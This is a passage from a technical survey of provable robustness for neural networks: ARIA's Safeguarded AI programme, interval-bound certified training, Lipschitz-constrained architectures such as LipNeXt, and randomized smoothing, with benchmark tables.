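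Other supporters reply that AI will soon do much of the modelling and proving. That would make proofs easier to produce, but a proof based on a wrong model would still be wrong about the world. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Ammann also suggests monitoring a system in use to check that its behaviour and surroundings still fit the model. For physical systems, a backup controller could take over when they do not. This makes errors in the model less dangerous if the monitor detects them before they cause harm.

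### The Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions.

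The programme originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain these abilities anyway. ARIA has since cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

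Its first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have usually required a lot of expert labour, which ARIA hopes AI can take over.

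By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had funds for applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites proposals in quarterly batches and expects to support only a few. The programme ends in late 2027.

A proof can also be about what an AI model produces instead of the model itself. If a model writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct, a small, trusted checker can verify the proof, and nobody needs a guarantee about the model. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software this way but says that it cannot replace work on AI safety. The method requires a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers can often write one for a firewall, but not for advice or conversation.

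## Training networks so that interval bounds can certify them

All the proofs described so far start from a finished network. Certified training adjusts the network's weights to make a later proof more likely to succeed. Most current methods build on the one that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018, which includes interval bounds in the training loss.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

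Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does on each example. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. If zᵢ is the correct label's score minus the score of rival i, the loss is

L(z) = log(1 + Σᵢ e^(−zᵢ))

With a single rival, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a margin of −2 gives 2.13.

Gowal and colleagues passed intervals through the network to get a lower limit mᵢ on each margin over the whole perturbation region. They then minimised

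κ L(z) + (1 − κ) L(m)

The first term concerns the original image, and the second uses L(m), an upper bound on the loss at any image in the region. If L(m) is below log 2 (about 0.69), every mᵢ is positive, so the intervals prove that the label is stable.

Starting with the full region works poorly because the intervals can grow extremely wide as they pass through an untrained network. The radius therefore starts at zero and grows gradually, while κ starts at 1 and falls. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that increasing the radius originally took hundreds of passes through the training data. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this process in 2021, partly by choosing starting weights that prevent the intervals from growing so wide.

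### Mixing intervals with attacks

Training can lower the interval term by making the network more stable or by simplifying it until intervals describe it well. Simplifying the network reduces its accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured this loss on the seven-layer network that most of this research uses, which has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. The network classified 91.27% of unperturbed images correctly after ordinary training, but 67.49% after interval training at ε = 2/255.

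Later methods weaken the interval term. SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses PGD to find a bad image in the region and passes intervals only over a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP, from 2024, keeps the full region but mixes two losses:

α L(interval) + (1 − α) L(attack)

Here L(attack) is the loss at the worst image that PGD finds, so the true worst-case loss lies between L(attack) and the interval-bound loss. The best α in Mao and colleagues' experiments was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A mixed loss can understate the true worst case, but the guarantee remains sound because a separate verifier still has to prove each label stable after training.

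The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each verifier could certify at a perturbation radius of 2/255. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final scores.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
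| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Interval bounds can certify almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, even though it has the highest certified accuracy of the three. They help train it, but the proofs come from branch and bound, which is feasible because few neurons are unstable (between 1.5% and 3.4%, by Mao and colleagues' estimates). Certifying the 10,000 test images took about 75 hours on one GPU, or 27 seconds per image.

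### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Researchers have often found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds give a better estimate of the worst-case loss. Lee and colleagues in 2021 and Jovanović and colleagues in 2022 each proposed an explanation involving how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights.

Gradient descent relies on small steps having predictable effects, so a bound that jumps suddenly can mislead it. A single ReLU shows how CROWN's bounds can jump. Let its input be y = x + b, where x lies in [−1, 1] and b is a trainable parameter, and suppose we want a lower bound on ReLU(y) − y. CROWN's usual rule gives the line below the ReLU a slope of 1 if the range of y extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If b is just above 0, the slope is 1, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0. If b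 is just below 0, the slope is 0 and the bound is about −1. Interval arithmetic gives −(1 + b) in both cases, which is looser when b is positive but changes smoothly.

If tight bounds train poorly because the loss is jumpy and rough, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues reported that Gaussian smoothing makes training with tight relaxations possible. Even so, Mao and colleagues describe intervals as still the most effective choice.

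The paradox is weaker at small radii. In the CTBENCH comparison, training with CROWN-IBP bounds gave lower certified accuracy than training with intervals at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%) but higher at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%). Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to choose how much weight the tighter bounds should still have at the end of the widening phase. The best weight was close to zero at 8/255 and higher at 2/255.

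Another reason is that networks adapt to the bounds used in training. Intervals are very loose on an ordinary network, but in the table above they come within two points of branch and bound on the network trained with them. But making the intervals this tight restricts the network's weights. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the methods whose networks had the loosest intervals consistently had the highest certified accuracy.

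### What intervals cannot prove

There is a limit to how much training can tighten intervals. Suppose a classifier has one input x and must give a positive score at 0 and negative scores at −2 and 2. The function 1 − |x|, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has the correct sign within any radius r below 1 of each point. Over [−r, r], however, interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal r at once, so the lower bound is 1 − 2r, which is positive only if r is below ½.

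Another network does better:

0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(−x − 0.9)

Both ReLUs are zero throughout [−0.9, 0.9], so interval bounds prove the property at radius 0.9. They fail to prove it at 0.95, although the property still holds at every radius below 1. Changing the constants can move the failure point closer to 1, but no choice of constants removes it.

Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The specification is chosen after the network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a certifiable network for a radius fixed in advance, such as 0.9. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof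 of robustness at that radius.

Both theorems concern plain interval bounds, so neither limits what branch and bound can prove. They also don't establish how much accuracy an image classifier has to lose.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was trained on images altered by an attack (adversarial training). It is accurate and resists attacks well, but verifiers can usually prove little about it.

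De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to a mixed loss when the inputs to the student's last layer differ from the teacher's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which changes the attack half of MTL-IBP. It trains the student to match its probabilities for an attacked image to the teacher's for the original. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target margin between them is log 9, or about 2.2.

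The table compares these methods with De Palma's adversarially trained teachers. It also includes the standard-width network from Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark for the 2026 verification competition and a version of MTL-IBP that Kaulen and colleagues retuned. For the standard-width network, undecided images count as correct under attack. Downscaled ImageNet has the usual thousand classes but only 64 by 64 pixels per image.

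| Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Competition network | 83.54% | 72.62% | 66.04% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
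| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | – | 30.67% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images. The 17.4% on TinyImageNet is surprising because Mao and colleagues, and later Melis and colleagues, put the certified accuracy of such networks at roughly zero. But they had tried only ten images, spending up to 1,000 seconds on each.

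At a perturbation radius of 8/255, these networks' accuracy under attack is only about one point above their certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could add little. The low scores come from the trained networks themselves. Progress at this radius has almost stopped, since Shi and colleagues had already certified 34.97% in 2021. SortNet, whose design limits its sensitivity to input changes, reaches 40.39%.

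Progress has been greater on downscaled ImageNet, where Gowal and colleagues' method certified 6.13% of images and CC-Dist certifies more than twice that share. But CC-Dist still fails to certify about six images in seven.

### How much of the progress is tuning

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because papers in this field often compared a carefully tuned new method with old published figures for other methods. They put the main methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned each method systematically. Nearly all of the methods improved, and the newer ones lost much of their lead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method's lead over plain interval training in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

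Kaulen and colleagues argued that a single pair of clean and certified accuracies is a poor basis for comparing methods, because every method can trade one for the other. They gave each method 300 automated trials per benchmark and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of results for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

Older methods did much better than their published figures. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP training reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with the 67.60% and 57.11% reported in CTBENCH. At 8/255, all four main methods, including plain interval training, had results on the combined Pareto front.

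The re-evaluation also weakens the case for distillation. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, has higher certified accuracy than both distilled methods. A retuned SABR network, with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, beats AD-CERT on both measures. However, CC-Dist still has the higher clean accuracy, and nobody has tuned the distilled methods as much.

Distillation results depend on the setup. When Melis and colleagues reimplemented CC-Dist in their own framework, it certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, well below the 64.43% De Palma reported. They acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might close the gap. AD-CERT's lead of up to 5.4 points in that comparison is therefore weak evidence that its kind of distillation is better.

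These figures are all probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the results were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may be due to training on a fifth fewer images, since they took the validation set from the training set.

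Kaulen and colleagues got the same Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10 whether they allowed 100 or 1,000 seconds to verify each image. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Variation between training runs

The result of training also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The networks' mean accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images at ε = 0.007, with a limit of five minutes per image. It certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

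Le and Cao compared this spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so they concluded that such results were probably unconvincing.

That conclusion does not apply to certified training, because Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training. Mao and colleagues trained each certified method with three seeds, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.68 points. For plain interval training on MNIST it was 0.03 points, at a radius more than ten times as large as Le and Cao's. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were also consistent, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points around the mean. These spreads still matter for close comparisons, such as AD-CERT's 0.65-point lead over CC-Dist at 2/255.

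Scores vary widely among ordinary networks because a small difference in the radius a network can withstand makes a big difference to its score. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share fell from 81.6% to 22.3%. The seeds that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other (a correlation of 0.99), which suggests a lasting difference between the networks. But Le and Cao counted only successful proofs, so the low-scoring networks may be fragile or may just be hard to verify.

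### What the guarantee costs

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary training gives 91.27% clean accuracy and the competition network has 83.54%, so the guarantee nearly doubles the error rate. Adversarial training gives 88.23%, so more than half of the lost accuracy comes from making the network's robustness provable and the rest from making it robust. At 8/255, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 36 points lower than ordinary training's. On TinyImageNet it is only four points lower, but the radius there is smaller and ordinary training reaches just 47.96%.

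There is little evidence that larger networks reduce this loss of accuracy, and the error in interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers. De Palma trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, keeping most settings from the seven-layer network. Its clean accuracy was 74.01%, compared with 81.55% for the seven-layer network.

Extra width looks more promising but makes verification harder. The wider competition network had higher clean accuracy than the standard one, but lower certified accuracy and far more timeouts. In a preliminary trial by Kaulen and colleagues, a wide network gave very good results at 2/255, but standard-width networks still made up more than half of SABR's Pareto front. The trial allowed only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

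The evidence on larger datasets is harder to interpret. Downscaled ImageNet has almost 1.3 million training images, 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, yet CC-Dist's clean accuracy there is almost 12 points below its teacher's. The dataset also has a hundred times as many classes, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of more data from that of a harder task. Studies have found that extra generated images help networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity, but none of those studies tested the images with interval training.

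## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Interval training still relies on a verifier for the proof. Another line of work builds networks whose scores can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input, so a single run gives both a label and a proof that the label is stable, without a verifier.

### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function, L, is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If an image moves by a Euclidean distance r, the network's list of scores moves by at most Lr. The margin between the top score and a rival closes fastest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. If the scores move by d in total, each of the two then changes by d/√2, and the margin shrinks by √2 × d. The label therefore cannot change as long as r is below

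margin / (√2 × L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives three labels the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The margin is 0.4, so the radius is 0.4/1.414, or 0.283. At that distance, the worst possible change makes the top two scores equal at 0.7. Most papers in this field use a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This image's radius is larger than that, so the image would count as certified if the top label is correct.

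A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller perturbation could change its prediction.

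Knowing the Lipschitz constant isn't enough either, because a network with tiny margins gets tiny certified radii. Training usually subtracts an offset from the correct label's score before computing the loss, so to get a low loss the network has to score the correct label above the others by at least that much.

### Why layers should preserve length

The constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L for the whole network. This limit is quick to compute but usually very loose, because the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer shrinks.

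For example, let one layer double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and let the next layer halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With twenty such alternating layers, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, when they limited every weight matrix of a 145-million-parameter language model during training. The version that matched an ordinary model's accuracy had an upper limit on L of 10^264. Its behaviour on real text was far less extreme, with a largest internal value of 160 over 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

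Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect an input without changing its length, so each has a constant of 1. Multiplying two of them gives another orthogonal matrix, so the product of their constants is the exact constant of the combined matrix. The activation functions between the matrices should preserve changes too. A ReLU never magnifies a change, but it erases any change among negative inputs, which wastes margin. Researchers therefore prefer functions such as the absolute value, which preserves the size of any change that doesn't cross zero.

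The limit must also be a true upper bound. Some methods estimate a layer's constant with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is too small, dividing by it gives a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

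### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind, image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Earlier networks were much smaller, partly because orthogonal matrices are awkward to train. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which learns an unconstrained matrix V and converts it into the orthogonal matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Its convolutions also need a Fourier transform.

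LipNeXt changes the orthogonal matrix directly. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each entry, and the matrix is no longer orthogonal. In two dimensions, adding 0.03 and −0.03 to the off-diagonal entries of the identity matrix stretches every vector by 0.045%. A thousand such steps would stretch every vector by 57%.

LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. If A holds the correction, with each entry the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, then

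exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is a rotation, and a rotation times an orthogonal matrix is orthogonal. The full series is slow to compute, but training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms are enough. In the example, stopping at A²/2 leaves a stretch of one part in ten million. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to clear the accumulated error. Any error that remains, including rounding error, would have to come off the certified radius.

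### Shifts instead of convolutions and attention

An image classifier must also combine information from different parts of the picture. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours, but a weighted sum can destroy differences. Averaging each value with the next one turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of the picture's values), with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels beforehand, so each block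 shifts a different combination. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts cut certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Attention could also move information around, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Take a head that reads three tokens, 0, t and −t, and uses each number as its own query, key and value. A small change in the first token changes the head's output for that token by (1 + 2t²)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 for t = 1 and 67 for t = 10, and it grows without limit as t increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention in general has no finite Lipschitz constant.

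Researchers have tried replacing the product of query and key in attention with a distance. This gives a finite bound on sensitivity, but the bound grows with the length of the sequence. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

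| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

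A proof takes one run of the network, whatever the network's size. Training is also practical, since one pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter network, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

LipNeXt's improvement at the smaller radius is modest. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points, but BRONet trained with two million generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt, which is more than 20 times its size. They did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so nobody knows whether the gains from LipNeXt and from generated images would add up. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by a more convincing 8 points.

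The best network in *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer also trained from scratch on ImageNet alone, classifies 86.0% of images correctly, with no guarantee. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 is almost 45 points lower. Of that gap, 29 points are the difference in clean accuracy, which even a perfect verifier could not recover. The other 16 points come from images that LipNeXt classifies correctly but cannot certify.

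Some of those 16 points may come from looseness in the certificate, which assumes that the margin falls at the maximum rate in every direction. Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, but Lai and colleagues do for a BRONet with 37 million parameters on CIFAR-10. At 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its accuracy under attack was 76.1%, a gap of 6 points. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, a gap of 22 points.

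These radii are very small for a photograph of 150,528 values. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,296 values (less than 1% of the total) to change by one step each. Spread evenly over the whole image, the change is less than a tenth of a step per value. Even a radius of 1 is too small for every value to change by one step. CIFAR-10 papers use the same 36/255 radius on images with 49 times fewer values, so an evenly spread change can be seven times as large per value.

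### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's width (the number of channels) and depth separately, using 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and radius 1. Either doubling the depth or widening the network by about 41% doubles the number of parameters, so the two changes can be compared at equal size. The table shows certified accuracy.

| Approximate parameters | Width varies, 32 layers | Depth varies, width 2,048 |
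|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of size through width added 1.6 to 2 points, with no sign of slowing, while the gains from depth shrank from 2.3 points to nothing. However, the last figure for depth is doubtful, because another of the paper's comparisons lists the same configuration, 128 layers of width 2,048, at 28.9% certified accuracy, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. With the higher figure, quadrupling the size through depth would add 2.7 points instead of 0.6, still less than the 3.8 points from width.

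On the full dataset at radius 36/255, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points. If each further doubling added as much, reaching 50% would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect that size alone will close the gap with uncertified classifiers.

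### More training images

Larger networks may also need more data. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. A network of 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, had already found that generated images help certified and empirical robustness differently. They used a diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, to produce up to ten million more. Certified accuracy rose for all four designs they tested. The best reached 69.05% at ℓ2 radius 36/255, almost four points above the previous record they cite. SortNet rose to 41.78% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

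Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy barely improved beyond about a million generated images at any network size they tried. In adversarial training, Sven Gowal and colleagues had found in 2021 that going from one million images to 100 million still added about 2.6 points of accuracy under attack. Altstidl and colleagues think this is because a network with limited sensitivity soon does as well on new images as on its training images, and more data then helps little. LipNeXt's later results fit this account, since a larger network of a better design went well past 69%.

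They also added generated images when training with a method that combines interval bounds and attacks, and its performance fell sharply. Extra data therefore does not improve every certified training method.

Real images may help more. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with L = 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that doubling the number of images added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Given enough training, such a network had the capacity to fit the training images with almost perfect certified accuracy, even at radius 1, but it did much worse on new images.

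Their explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely on faint patterns. They removed the 512 strongest directions of variation from CIFAR-10, which left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network cannot rely on such faint patterns, because a small perturbation can erase them. It has to use stronger patterns, which seem to take more examples to learn.

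### From LipNeXt to a deployed model

LipNeXt learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Companies now train image models on far larger collections, and the best network trained this way in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reaches 89.3% on ImageNet when only a final linear layer is fitted to the task. Hu and colleagues leave training on large sets of captioned images to future work. Prach and Lampert's results suggest that such training could help, but nobody has tested this at billion-parameter scale.

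Developers of most current language models and many image models would have to change the architecture, not just the training procedure, to obtain this certificate, because these models use attention. Newhouse and colleagues replaced or rescaled the parts of a transformer that prevented a useful bound and kept its Lipschitz constant below 10, but its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 39.4% to 21.2%.

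The certificates also cover few tasks. They apply most naturally to a classifier that picks one label from a fixed list. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends them to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Brau and colleagues describe a version for text classifiers that measures the radius in edits to the input. Neither extension covers a model that writes open-ended text.

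## Certificates from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the network's outputs, whereas a built-in limit on sensitivity requires a special architecture. It makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the label on only a limited share of them.

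Earlier researchers had used this idea to certify an ImageNet classifier, but their radii were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that the votes can justify.

### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If a noisy copy gets label A with probability p, and p is above ½, the certified ℓ2 radius is

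σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 3.09 for p = 0.999. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that is consistent with p:

1. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r.
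2. Many different classifiers would give label A with probability p on the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image.
3. After the move, that classifier gives label A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹.
4. This is above ½ whenever r is below σΦ⁻¹(p), so no classifier with the same p can lose its majority within that distance.

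In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower p from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst, and it takes a move of at least 0.64 to lower it to 0.5.

The certified radius is exact for a classifier that has a flat boundary. Other classifiers may be more robust than their certificates show. For example, a network that gives every input the same label has an infinite true radius. But Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

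The guarantee covers only the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for every prediction. On ImageNet, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies, and the program declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can exploit these refusals by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

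### The price of samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classified 100,000 new copies, counted the votes for that label and calculated a lower limit on p. The limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so these certificates are sound only with high probability.

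Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p is 1. If all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take 24 million noisy copies of an image, all classified the same way. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to classify 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters. At that speed, 24 million copies would take more than seven hours. The copies can be processed in parallel, so more hardware shortens the wait but does little to enlarge the radius.

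Adding more noise raises the cap on the certified radius but also obscures the image. In the ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore usually certify a few hundred images at most. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. A real network is not linear, so a radius calculated this way is guaranteed for the network only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

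### Diffusion models as noise removers

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added to the images. A company therefore could not simply certify the classifier it already had. A later method puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the denoiser and the existing classifier can be treated as a single classifier.

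In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they are already trained to denoise. The program picks the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy picture for that step, and removes all the noise in one pass. Using the full sequence of steps would be slower and would let errors build up.

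The denoiser still makes errors, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. To train the classifier on such errors, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, added noise to each training image, adjusted the noise to increase the classifier's error, and trained on the denoised result. Their ImageNet system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of earlier methods.

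| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
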